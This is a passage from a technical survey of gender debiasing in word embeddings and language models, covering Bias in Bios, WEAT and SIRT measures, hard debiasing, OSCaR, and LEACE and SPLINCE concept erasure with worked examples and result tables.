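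Displacement is a poor measure of damage on its own, because it includes the intended change. When a projection removes *g* from vectors of length 1, each vector moves by |*w·g*|, so the average displacement of the neutral words equals the direct bias they had before. Rotating the whole embedding would also move nearly every vector but leave all cosines and neighbours unchanged. Neighbour overlap is closer to what users care about, though it counts harmless replacements as losses.

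### Bias in Bios and accuracy on a task

If the vectors feed a classifier, the obvious measure of retention is the classifier's accuracy on its main task. Much of the evidence on debiasing comes from one such task, which uses the dataset from *Bias in Bios* (2019). De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built it by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They collected 397,340 English biographies covering 28 occupations. The task is to predict the occupation from the biography without its first sentence. Gender is the protected attribute, and its labels come from the pronouns, so the dataset treats gender as binary.

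The occupations range in size from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. A classifier that always predicted "professor" would be right about 30% of the time, which is the baseline for judging accuracy on this task.

For each occupation *y*, De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier recognizes:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_y = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{woman}, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{man}, Y=y)$$

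A classifier based on word counts correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 points (women's rate minus men's). Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier identified, so a recruiter relying on it would see a smaller share of women. Across occupations, the gap correlated strongly with the share of women in the occupation (0.82 to 0.86, depending on the representation). When the researchers deleted first names, pronouns and titles from the texts, the correlation was still 0.71 to 0.74.

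The same figures show why researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy for any combination of task label and protected group. The classifier recognized 68.6% of surgeons overall but 54.5% of the women. Because most surgeons in the data are men, the overall figure is close to the men's, and an edit could lower accuracy for women while hardly changing it.

A neural network used as a probe could still predict gender from biographies after the obvious gender words were deleted. Its accuracy was 68.2% on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations. It relied heavily on words such as "women", "husband" and "mother".

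### Why ordinary benchmarks miss lost gender meaning

A benchmark score is an average over many items, and few items in ordinary benchmarks depend on gender. Debiasing is most likely to do harm on those few items, but they have little effect on the score. If 2% of the puzzles in an analogy test depended on gender, an edit that made the embedding fail all of them would lower the score by at most two percentage points.

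Dev and colleagues found this pattern when they projected the he–she direction out of GloVe. The similarity score fell from 0.697 to 0.693 and the analogy score from 0.674 to 0.668. They also trained a model for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Projection lowered the model's score on the usual test data only from 87.3 to 87.1. But the probability it gave that "A matriarch sold a watch" entails "A woman sold a watch" fell from 97% to 16%.

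They therefore designed two tests of the gender meaning that an edit should keep. One of them, WEAT*, uses the WEAT formula with different word lists. Its target words are gendered words such as "man", "son", "woman" and "daughter", and its attribute words are gendered by definition, such as "gentleman" and "matriarch". A higher score means the edit preserved more of this meaning. With only "he" and "she" as attribute words, the projection that had barely changed the benchmarks cut the score from 1.845 to 0.385.

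The longer attribute lists are flawed because the male list contains "manager", "governor", "mayor" and "poet", which Dev and colleagues count as neutral occupations when they test for stereotypes. These words are on the male list because English also has feminine forms such as "manageress" and "mayoress". An edit that made "manager" neutral could get a lower WEAT* score as a result.

The Sentence Inference Retention Test (SIRT) measures the same kind of meaning in a model's output. Templates generate about 47,000 sentence pairs in which the first sentence entails the second ("The lady bought a bagel", "The woman bought a bagel") and about as many in which it contradicts it ("The lady bought a bagel", "The man bought a bagel"). The entailment pairs go in only one direction because every mother is a woman but not every woman is a mother. The scores include the average probability the model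 assigns to the correct answer and the share of pairs it gets right. With unedited GloVe vectors, the model got 96.7% of the entailments and 88.8% of the contradictions right, a level that debiasing should aim to preserve.

### Removing one component at a time

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, applied several of these measures to the same sequence of edits. They took vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec and FastText (another algorithm for computing word vectors), scaled them to length 1, and ran principal component analysis on the differences within gendered word pairs, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done. They used all the components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variance each explains. The first explained about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%. These shares call for some caution because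 a small set of difference vectors spans only a few dimensions, whichever words are used.

Kresin and colleagues removed the first component, then the first two, and so on, measuring the vectors each time. In all three embeddings, direct bias fell almost to zero after the first removal and stayed there. WEAT fell more slowly and sometimes rose again, in a different pattern for each embedding. Mean displacement grew with every component removed, and neighbour overlap declined overall. When they removed each component on its own, only the first had much effect on direct bias, and none had a strong effect on WEAT.

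Two of these results follow largely from the definitions. Direct bias is length along the gender direction, and the first component is an estimate of that direction, so removing it ought to bring direct bias close to zero. Displacement after removing the components *u*₁ to *u*ₖ is

$$\|v - v'\| = \sqrt{(v \cdot u_1)^2 + \dots + (v \cdot u_k)^2}$$

which can never shrink as *k* grows. The results for WEAT and for neighbour overlap did not have to come out as they did, and they are the more informative part of the study.

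A formula from Schröder and colleagues helps to explain WEAT's behaviour. They rewrite a word's association score as

$$s(w,A,B) = \frac{w}{\|w\|}\cdot(\hat{a} - \hat{b})$$

where *â* and *b̂* are the averages of the male and female attribute vectors, each scaled to length 1. WEAT therefore also measures length along a direction, the one from the average female word to the average male word. Removing a principal component takes away only the part that this direction shares with the component. Cosines then rescale the shortened vectors, so what is left of an association can grow as well as shrink.

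Kresin and colleagues conclude that the bias WEAT measures is spread over many dimensions. The spread seems to depend on the embedding and the word lists. When Dev and colleagues removed only the he–she direction from GloVe, the WEAT score for occupations fell from 1.768 to 0.618, so in that case one direction accounted for most of the measured bias.

Kresin and colleagues also did not find a best number of components to remove. Someone who cares only about direct bias would stop after one, while someone who wants a low WEAT score might remove more. But each removal changes more of the words' neighbours, and the next one may not lower the score.

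### Drawing and reading a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots removal against retention. For Bias in Bios, the horizontal axis usually shows how well a new probe recovers gender from the edited vectors, and the vertical axis shows how well a new classifier predicts occupation. Each edited version of the vectors is one point. Most methods have a setting that controls the strength of the edit, such as the number of INLP rounds, and varying it traces a curve. A method without such a setting gives a single point.

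At one end of the graph, the unedited vectors have the highest gender leakage and usually high occupation accuracy. At the other end, replacing every vector with the same one would hide gender completely but leave occupation accuracy at about 30%. A useful method reduces gender leakage while keeping occupation accuracy high.

Which corner of a plot shows the best results depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, plot gender leakage on that axis, so the best results are at the upper left. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) plots erasure success there instead, so the best results are at the upper right.

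The slope of the trade-off curve shows how much other information is lost when slightly more of the concept is removed. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* varies the strength of removal by changing how many dimensions remain after the edit. On the Bias in Bios dataset, cutting dimensions beyond some point hid gender only slightly better but considerably reduced occupation accuracy. Results for the strongest edit alone would not show that a milder one was nearly as effective. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) makes a similar case for tracking the whole course of an erasure, and its method works in small steps partly to allow this.

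Suppose method P leaves gender accuracy at 60% and occupation accuracy at 78%, and method R leaves them at 62% and 75%. P is better on both measures. Method Q, at 52% and 74%, removes more gender information than P but also loses more occupation information. The choice between P and Q depends on whether a user values eight points less gender leakage more than four points of occupation accuracy. Adding the two measures into one score would assume an answer without stating it.

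### Why one score cannot rank methods

A method's position on the graph also depends on the probe used to measure removal. INLP, for example, hid gender in GloVe vectors from a linear classifier but not from a small neural network, so the same edit looks like nearly complete removal when plotted with the linear classifier and a modest improvement when plotted with the network. The vertical axis usually covers only one task. Some methods use the occupation labels when editing the vectors, and these can keep occupation accuracy high while losing information that a different task would need.

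Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, show how much removal measures can disagree. They trained the language model RoBERTa on Bias in Bios after changing the training data in one of three ways. Oversampling repeats examples, and subsampling discards them, until each occupation has equal numbers of men and women. Scrubbing deletes names and gendered words. CEAT is a version of WEAT for models whose word vectors depend on context. The last column is the correlation between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women. Lower is better in every column.

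| Training data | Compression of gender | CEAT | Gap correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 |

Scrubbing is clearly the best method when measured by compression, but subsampling is best when measured by the gap correlation. CEAT detects no difference between any of the debiased models and the original. Orgad and colleagues trust compression most, partly because the subsampled model's gap correlation rose back to 0.70 when they retrained only its final layer.

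Retention measures can also disagree. In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) compared three ways of removing stereotypes about combinations of gender and race. Their Embedding Coherence Test checks whether groups keep the same order of similarity to a list of words after the edit, and their Embedding Quality Test measures the share of analogies completed correctly. On Word2Vec, the mildest method, partial projection, scored highest on coherence (0.9996, against 0.9985 for each of the others) but lowest on analogies (2.0%, against about 3%). The pattern was the same on GloVe.

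The Embedding Coherence Test measures different things in different papers. Dev and colleagues use it to check whether occupations fall in the same order when ranked by similarity to male words and to female words, so a high score means that bias is low. For Kocadag and colleagues, a high score means that the edit preserved the original similarities.

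## Keeping legitimate associations: word lists and rotation

Projection can erase legitimate associations. In an inference test by Dev and colleagues, it cut the model's probability that a sentence about "a matriarch" implies the same sentence about "a woman" from 97% to 16%. After projection, the model assigned 62% to the answer that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second.

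Between 2016 and 2020, researchers proposed several ways to remove stereotypes while keeping legitimate associations. Hard debiasing exempts a list of gendered words from projection. Gender-preserving debiasing trains a network with separate aims for different groups of words. OSCaR rotates vectors instead of deleting any part of them.

### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing is the full method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. It divides the vocabulary into gender-specific words, such as "brother" and "waitress", and all other words, which it treats as neutral. Two operations follow:

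1. *Neutralize.* Project the gender direction out of every neutral word, then scale the vector back to length 1.
2. *Equalize.* For each listed pair, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", replace everything outside the gender direction with the pair's average, and give the two words equal and opposite gender components.

If *ν* is the pair's average after projection and *g* is the gender direction, the equalized vectors are

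$$w' = \nu \pm \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\; g$$

Suppose the first of three coordinates measures gender. Let "grandmother" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), "grandfather" be (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and the neutralized word "babysit" be (0, 1, 0). The cosine of "babysit" is 0.8 with "grandmother" and 0 with "grandfather". Equalizing changes "grandmother" to (0.82, 0.4, 0.4) and "grandfather" to (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4), so "babysit" now has a cosine of 0.4 with both. The two words differ more in gender than before, because the size of their gender components grew from 0.6 to 0.82.

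Equalizing also removes differences that some users need. A language model should assign a higher probability to "grandfather a regulation" than to "grandmother a regulation", because people never use "grandmother" this way. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a softer version that balances removing gender against keeping the dot products between all word vectors close to their original values, but it removed less bias.

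The method depends on its list of gender-specific words. To build it, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched 26,377 common words for dictionary definitions containing terms such as "female" or "brother", then checked the results by hand, which left 218 words. They dropped "mating", for example, because its definition mentions a female but the word is not specific to one gender. A linear classifier trained on the 218 words then labeled the rest of the 3 million entries, which brought the list to 6,449.

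The classifier was over 99% accurate in cross-validation, which is easy to achieve because nearly all words are neutral. Its F-score, which combines the share of flagged words that belong on the list with the share of listed words it flags, was only 0.63 out of 1.

The gender direction is also less stable than the method assumes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, retrained GloVe on a text with extra copies of the sentences containing "boy". The length of the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Their own method first removes a direction that appears to encode word frequency, then applies hard debiasing.

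### Gender-preserving debiasing

If the classifier wrongly flags a stereotyped word as gender-specific, hard debiasing leaves the stereotype in place. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) raise this objection in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* and replace the two groups of words with four. Their lists contain 223 feminine words, 223 masculine words, 1,031 neutral words and 166 stereotyped professions.

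They train an autoencoder on GloVe vectors. Its first half, the encoder, turns each vector into a new one of the same size, and its second half tries to reconstruct the original. The encoder's output is the debiased embedding. Training minimizes a weighted sum of four errors:

$$L = L_r + 0.0001\,(L_f + L_m + L_g)$$

- *L_f* is the error of a small network that should output 1 for feminine words and 0 for all others, so the encoder has to keep femininity recoverable.
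- *L_m* does the same for masculine words.
- *L_g* is the sum of the squared dot products between the gender direction and the neutral and stereotyped words. It is zero when all of these words are at right angles to gender.
- *L_r* is the reconstruction error, which penalizes the loss of any other meaning.

Reconstruction has by far the largest weight, and it conflicts with the aim of removing stereotypes. The original vector of "nurse" includes its stereotype, so a network can reconstruct that vector accurately only if the encoder keeps the stereotype in some form. The encoder can satisfy both aims by moving that information away from the gender direction.

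Kaneko and Bollegala tested the result on SemBias, a set of 440 questions, each with four word pairs. The embedding's answer is the pair whose difference vector is closest in direction to he–she. The right answer is a pair such as waiter–waitress, and one of the wrong answers is a stereotype such as doctor–nurse. Unedited GloVe got 80.2% right, hard debiasing 84.1% and the new method 84.3%.

A subset of 40 questions uses two gender pairs that were missing from the training lists. Unedited GloVe answered 57.5% of these correctly. Hard debiasing answered only 25% correctly and chose the stereotype 47.5% of the time. Gender-preserving debiasing got 65%, but a plain autoencoder with no debiasing aims got 62.5%, only one question fewer. The subset therefore shows how badly a word list can fail on words it omits, but it is weak evidence for the four separate aims.

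Later tests also suggest that gender-preserving debiasing leaves much of the stereotype in place. Wang and colleagues took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, excluding gender-specific ones, and used a clustering algorithm to split them into two groups. The groups matched the original leanings perfectly with gender-preserving vectors, as they did with unedited GloVe. The match was 62% with hard debiasing, where 50% is chance. The WEAT score for career and family words was 1.81 both before and after gender-preserving debiasing.

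### Rotating occupation away from gender

OSCaR, short for Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification, rests on the view that an embedding may store both gender and occupation, provided the two are independent. Dev and colleagues rotate the occupation direction until it is at right angles to the gender direction:

1. Take the gender direction *v*₁ from "he" and "she". Take the occupation direction *v*₂ as the line along which ten occupation words, including "scientist", "nurse" and "banker", vary most.
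2. Find the plane that contains both directions. With 300-dimensional vectors, each word has two coordinates in this plane and 298 outside it, which stay as they are.
3. Keep *v*₁ fixed and rotate *v*₂ within the plane until the angle between them is 90°.
4. Rotate the part of every other word vector that lies in the plane, by an amount that depends on its angle to *v*₁. Vectors near the gender direction hardly move, and vectors near the occupation direction move most.

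Let *θ′* be the original angle between the two directions, and *φ* a word's angle from *v*₁, measured on the same side as *v*₂. The formulas in the paper then reduce to

$$\varphi_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} 90^\circ \times \dfrac{\varphi}{\theta'} & \text{if } \varphi \le \theta' \\[2ex] 180^\circ - 90^\circ \times \dfrac{180^\circ - \varphi}{180^\circ - \theta'} & \text{if } \varphi > \theta' \end{cases}$$

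A vector on the other side of *v*₁ turns by the same amount as the vector pointing in the opposite direction. If the two directions start 60° apart, a word on the occupation direction moves from 60° to 90°, a word at 30° moves to 45°, and a word at 120° moves to 135°.

No vector changes length, so a word such as "matriarch" can keep nearly all of its gender component. Some occupations also keep much of theirs. For example, the word that moved from 30° to 45° still has a cosine of 0.71 with gender within the plane, down from 0.87. OSCaR makes the general direction of occupation neutral without making each occupation neutral.

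The paper is inconsistent about which direction stays fixed. The steps above follow its method section, where the fixed direction, *v*₁, is gender. In its experimental section, *v*₁ is occupation and *v*₂ is he–she, and Dev's *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* does the same. Both versions end with the directions at right angles, but in the second the gendered words would move most. The reason for expecting "matriarch" to keep its meaning therefore applies only to the first version, and the published scores may come from the second.

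### OSCaR's results

Dev and colleagues compared OSCaR with the main methods of 2020, several years before LEACE. The table gives their results for GloVe. Neutrality is the average probability that the inference model assigns to the correct answer, "neither", for 1.9 million sentence pairs such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The woman bought a bagel". Entailment is the average probability it assigns to the correct answer for SIRT's entailment pairs. The last two columns are WEAT* scores. Higher is better in every column.

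| | Neutrality | Entailment | WEAT*, gendered words | WEAT*, first names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 32.1 | 89.5 | 1.856 | 1.874 |
| Projection | 38.2 | 81.0 | 1.207 | 1.389 |
| Hard debiasing | 34.7 | 66.8 | 1.554 | 0.822 |
| INLP | 49.9 | 74.8 | 1.368 | 0.873 |
| OSCaR | 40.0 | 84.5 | 1.396 | 1.543 |

On the two inference measures, OSCaR did better than projection and hard debiasing. INLP removed more than twice as much of the stereotype as OSCaR, raising neutrality by 17.8 points compared with 7.9, but it lowered entailment by 14.7 points, compared with 5 for OSCaR. A user who mainly wants to prevent stereotyped inferences might reasonably choose INLP.

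Hard debiasing would look better if the table showed accuracy. It lowered the model's confidence in correct entailments, but the model still answered 89.1% of the pairs correctly, close to OSCaR's 91.1%. Hard debiasing also preserved more of the meaning of gendered words than OSCaR did, perhaps because its word lists cover many of them.

The comparison favors OSCaR in one respect, since most of the tests concern gender and occupation, the two concepts it separates. However, the test occupations differ from the ten that define the direction. On a WEAT test of mathematics and art words, the score after OSCaR was 0.307, slightly worse than after projection (0.282) and clearly worse than after INLP (0.192).

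In the language model RoBERTa, by contrast, OSCaR raised neutrality from 34.9 to 56.6, the highest score of any method, and entailment stayed at about 95. Entailment scores also held steady with projection and hard debiasing, and fell about two points with INLP. The researchers edited only the word vectors in RoBERTa's first layer and then trained the whole network further. The other layers could still supply the gender meaning that the edit had removed, so the small losses are weak evidence of what the edits do to vectors used on their own.

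Members of the same group later revised the approach to repeat the correction several times (Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues, 2023, *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization*). They report that earlier methods did not make the concepts fully orthogonal, and that the new one does so for more than two concepts at once.

### How exempted words can reveal gender

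Hard debiasing can make a later classifier more biased. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) reports this for neural networks trained to predict occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies. The paper compares four inputs: ordinary GloVe vectors, ordinary GloVe vectors with explicit gender words removed from the biographies, hard-debiased vectors, and vectors from a stronger version of hard debiasing. The gap is the difference between the shares of women and men in an occupation whom the network classifies correctly, averaged over occupations. The last column is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts gender from the network's summary of each biography.

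| | Occupation accuracy | Gap | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gender words deleted | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Prost and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the way gender signals add up over a text. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and each has a small gender component that may point either way. Together, these components form noise that hides the clearer signal from words such as "she" and "his". Hard debiasing removes this noise because it sets the neutral words' components to zero but keeps those of the gendered words.

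For example, suppose a biography has one gendered word, with a component of +0.4 or −0.4, and 19 neutral words whose components vary independently by about 0.1. The neutral words' total typically varies by 0.1 × √19, or about 0.44, which is enough to hide the gendered word in many biographies. Hard debiasing sets the neutral words' components to zero, so the biography's total is exactly +0.4 or −0.4, and a network can infer gender from the sign.

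Results from real biographies fit this account. Prost and colleagues averaged the gender components of the words in each biography. The men's and women's averages overlapped heavily when all words were included, but separated clearly at zero when only gender-specific words were.

Their remedy, strong debiasing, projects the gender direction out of every word without exception and equalizes the listed pairs, so "he" and "she" end up with the same vector. Both steps matter. Projection alone left a gap of 0.103, slightly larger than with untreated GloVe, probably because "he" and "she" also differ outside the gender direction. Equalizing alone reduced the gap to 0.080.

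Strong debiasing suits occupation prediction, because that task does not depend on whether a person is male or female. It would not suit the matriarch test, since a model cannot distinguish "king" from "queen" if their vectors are identical.

In coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, exempting gendered words from hard debiasing left more bias in one type of sentence and slightly less in another. Wang and colleagues trained a coreference system on several versions of GloVe and tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." They measured how much better the system did when the correct answer matched the stereotype. In the first of the dataset's two sentence types, the difference was 29.0 points with untreated vectors, 19.7 with hard debiasing that exempted gendered words, and 10.4 with hard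 debiasing of all words. In the second type, the differences were 15.2, 2.3 and 3.6 points.

### Who decides which associations are legitimate

Someone has to decide which associations to keep, and researchers disagree. Kaneko and Bollegala expect "beard" to stay close to male nouns and "bikini" to female ones, which they think would help a recommendation system. Bolukbasi and colleagues treat "beard" as a word with exceptions, because some women have beards, and they mention "rabbi" for a similar reason. They add that the word list should ideally suit the application. Crowd workers in the United States provided their stereotype ratings, and two annotators chose Kaneko and Bollegala's neutral words.

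Similarity benchmarks contain such judgements too. Kaneko and Bollegala found that people in one benchmark rated "sexy" as closer to "lady" and "girl" than to "man" and "guy". An embedding can score well on this benchmark by keeping the stereotype. Kaneko and Bollegala therefore added the missing counterparts, such as baby–father where the data had only baby–mother, and gave each new pair the original pair's rating.

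First names are hard for any word list to cover. Hard debiasing cut the WEAT* score for names from 1.874 to 0.822, which Dev and colleagues count as lost information. They point out that names can't be equalized because they don't come in pairs like "uncle" and "aunt". A system that resolves pronouns needs to know that "Maria" is usually a woman's name. But losing that information might make a system that ranks CVs fairer, since names are among the clearest signs of an applicant's gender.

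Automatically extending word lists introduces errors. In *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing of Distributional Word Vector Spaces*, Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) add the nearest neighbours of each listed word, taken from an embedding designed to capture synonyms. This added "niece" and "stepmother" to their female list, but also "parent", "sire" and "jealously". For languages without lists, they use pairs of translated words to map the foreign vectors into the English space, then apply the edit made for English. They report that this removes or weakens the bias.

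Applying English word lists to other languages also carries over English assumptions about gender. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) gives the example of "doctor", which has strong male associations in English. In many Slavic and Baltic languages, the word is less strongly associated with men, or is even associated with women. More than 70% of doctors are women in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, compared with 36% in the United States. German and Czech nouns for professions usually mark gender, so deleting gender altogether would also make it impossible for a translator to produce the correct form.

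All of these methods also treat gender as binary, because they define it by pairs such as he–she. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that English embeddings represent other genders poorly or not at all, and that leaving people out can itself harm them. A longer list of male and female words would not solve this. The rotation Dev and colleagues use could in principle separate other pairs of concepts, but it needs a reliable direction for each concept, and rare words may not provide one.

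### Factual gender in newer language models

The same conflict affects large language models. *GKnow* (2026) describes evidence that their internal representations mix gender bias with factual gender (gender that follows from a word's definition or from known facts). It also cites a 2023 study in which bias mitigation damaged factual gender information.

Limisiewicz and colleagues try to separate stereotypical from factual gender signals in Llama, a family of language models from Meta. To find the stereotype signal, they put 219 professions into prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because" and record the model's internal vectors. To find the factual signal, they do the same with 13 word pairs such as "king" and "queen". They then change the model's weights to remove the dimensions that covary with the stereotype signal, except those where it is small relative to the factual signal.

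They prove that this kind of erasure leaves factual gender untouched if the stereotype and factual gender occupy directions at right angles, but say that real models are unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the edit removed about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype in each layer, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender. Factual gender was concentrated in a few dimensions, while the stereotype was spread over hundreds.

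To see the effect on the model's behavior, they measured how strongly its preference for "he" over "she" depended on people's ratings of each word's stereotyped and factual gender. The ordinary edit in the table uses LEACE without protecting factual gender.

| | Stereotype effect | Factual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, original | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| Ordinary edit | 0.098 | 0.159 |
| Protected edit | 0.119 | 0.206 |
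| Llama 3 8B, original | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| Ordinary edit | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| Protected edit | 0.140 | 0.209 |

Protection kept more factual gender information in both models, but it also kept more of the stereotype. In Llama 2 13B the tradeoff was favorable, because the ratio of factual to stereotype effect rose from 1.6 with the ordinary edit to 1.7 with the protected one. In Llama 3 the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.5, so protection mostly just weakened the edit.

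Protection made a clearer difference in translation. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited a translation model and tested whether it gave professions the correct gender in German and Czech. The ordinary and protected edits both reduced the model's reliance on stereotypes. But the ordinary edit widened the gap in accuracy between male and female characters from 3.7 to 10.0 points in German and from 2.1 to 17.7 in Czech. With the protected edit, the gap was 3.3 points in German and 14.6 in Czech. Protecting more of the factual signal reduced the Czech gap to 7.2 points but made the model rely more on stereotypes.

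## Linear erasure that changes the vectors least or protects a task

A projection is defined by its kernel, the directions it sends to zero, and its range, the directions it leaves unchanged. For the projections used in hard debiasing and INLP, only the kernel is chosen, and the range is then everything orthogonal to it. LEACE and SPLINCE also set the range, LEACE to move the vectors as little as possible and SPLINCE to preserve their covariance with a task.

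### What linear guardedness requires

A representation is linearly guarded against an attribute when no linear predictor does better than the best constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this happens exactly when every number in the vector has zero covariance with the attribute. For a two-valued attribute, it is the same as both groups having the same average vector. If *z* is 1 for women and 0 for men, *p* is the share of women, and *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the average vectors of the two groups, then

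$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, z) = p(1-p)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

so the covariance vanishes exactly when the averages coincide.

"Better" here means a lower loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions. The proof assumes that the loss is convex, meaning that the average penalty for several predictions is never smaller than the penalty for their average. Because of this, replacing each woman's prediction from any linear predictor with the women's average prediction, and each man's with the men's, cannot raise the expected loss. A linear predictor's average over a group equals its prediction for the group's average vector, so if the two average vectors are equal, everyone now has the same prediction. That constant prediction does at least as well as the original predictor.

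The converse is easiest to see with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The best constant guess gives everyone the same probability *p* of being a woman. At that guess, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the classifier's weights is −Cov(*x*, *z*). If any number in the vector covaries with gender, a small weight on it lowers the loss, so the constant guess is not the best linear predictor.

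Accuracy and AUROC are not convex losses, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them. Suppose a feature is 0 for every man, −1 for two thirds of the women and 2 for the other third. The average is zero for both men and women, so logistic regression would ignore the feature. But someone who set a cut-off at −0.5 by hand would guess gender correctly for 83% of people in a balanced sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AUROC.

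They also stress that the guarantee holds for the data used to fit the edit. A fully trained linear probe must fail on those data, so its failure there is not evidence about vectors outside them. On new data, the averages differ slightly because of estimation error. If the vectors are rescaled to have equal variance in all directions, the squared difference grows in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* is the number of fitting cases.

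### Whiten, project, unwhiten

A linear edit replaces *x* with *Px* + *b*, where *P* is a matrix and *b* a constant vector. If the original vectors have covariance *c* with the attribute, the edited vectors have covariance *Pc* with it. The edit achieves guardedness whenever *Pc* = 0, which holds for many matrices. For two groups, the single projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues is one of them, because the difference between the group averages points along *c*.

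Belrose and colleagues looked for the matrix that changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. The solution has three steps:

1. *Whiten.* Subtract the average vector *μ*, then rescale and mix the numbers so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions covary. The matrix that does this is *W* = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors.
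2. *Project.* The attribute's covariance direction is now *Wc*. Delete it with an ordinary orthogonal projection.
3. *Unwhiten.* Undo the rescaling and add the average back.

For a two-valued attribute, the steps combine into

$$r(x) = x - c\;\frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c}$$

Apart from a constant, the numerator of the fraction is the least-squares prediction of the attribute from the vector. LEACE therefore predicts how female or male a vector looks and subtracts a matching multiple of the difference between the group averages.

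Whitening helps because it makes the numbers uncorrelated. In whitened coordinates, a single direction carries all the covariance with gender. Each number in the original vector is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates, and the closest approximation to it that has no covariance with gender drops that direction's term and keeps the other weights unchanged. This holds for each number separately, so the same edit is optimal no matter how much importance a user gives each number.

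Belrose and colleagues give an example in which an orthogonal projection changes the vectors more than LEACE does. Let *x*₁ and *z* be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the vector be (*x*₁, *x*₂), where *x*₂ = *x*₁ + *z*. Only *x*₂ covaries with *z*. An orthogonal projection sets *x*₂ to zero, a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces *x*₂ with *x*₁, which partly reconstructs it without using *z*, so the mean squared change is 1. The result, (*x*₁, *x*₁), is an oblique projection.

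An even smaller edit is possible when every case's attribute is known at the time of editing. It subtracts the effect of the actual label instead of the predicted one, which moves each group's average onto the overall average. A hiring system could use it only if it recorded each applicant's gender, whereas ordinary LEACE needs labels only for the data used to fit it.

On BERT vectors of the Bias in Bios biographies, LEACE was the only method in the comparison that reduced a linear gender probe to chance with a small edit. A method that searches for a projection by gradient descent came close but took about a hundred times as long. With LEACE, accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between the sexes (a root mean square over professions) fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors,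 accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158. A retrained classifier can widen the gap again because guardedness equalizes the averages for men and women over the whole population, while the gap compares them within a profession.

### Keeping the covariance with a task

LEACE never looks at the task. If the vectors' covariance with a task label lies partly along the protected direction, LEACE deletes that part. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second constraint. With *t* for the covariance between the vectors and the task label, their method, SPLINCE, requires

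$$Pc = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad Pt = t$$

and among the matrices that satisfy both, it takes the one that changes the vectors least. The general formula is

$$P = W^{+}V\,(U^{\top}V)^{-1}\,U^{\top}W$$

where *W*⁺ undoes the whitening. The columns of *U* span everything at right angles to the attribute direction after whitening. The columns of *V* span the directions that the edited vectors may occupy, which must include the task direction. If *V* is the same as *U*, the formula reduces to LEACE.

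A two-dimensional example makes the difference concrete. Suppose the vectors have average zero and are already white, with attribute direction *c* = (1, 0) and task direction *t* = (0.6, 0.8). LEACE deletes the first coordinate, so the task direction becomes (0, 0.8). SPLINCE uses the matrix

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which sends (1, 0) to zero and keeps (0.6, 0.8) exactly. LEACE moves each vector by its first coordinate *x*₁, a mean squared change of 1. SPLINCE moves it by *x*₁ − 0.75*x*₂, for a mean squared change of 1 + 0.5625 = 1.5625.

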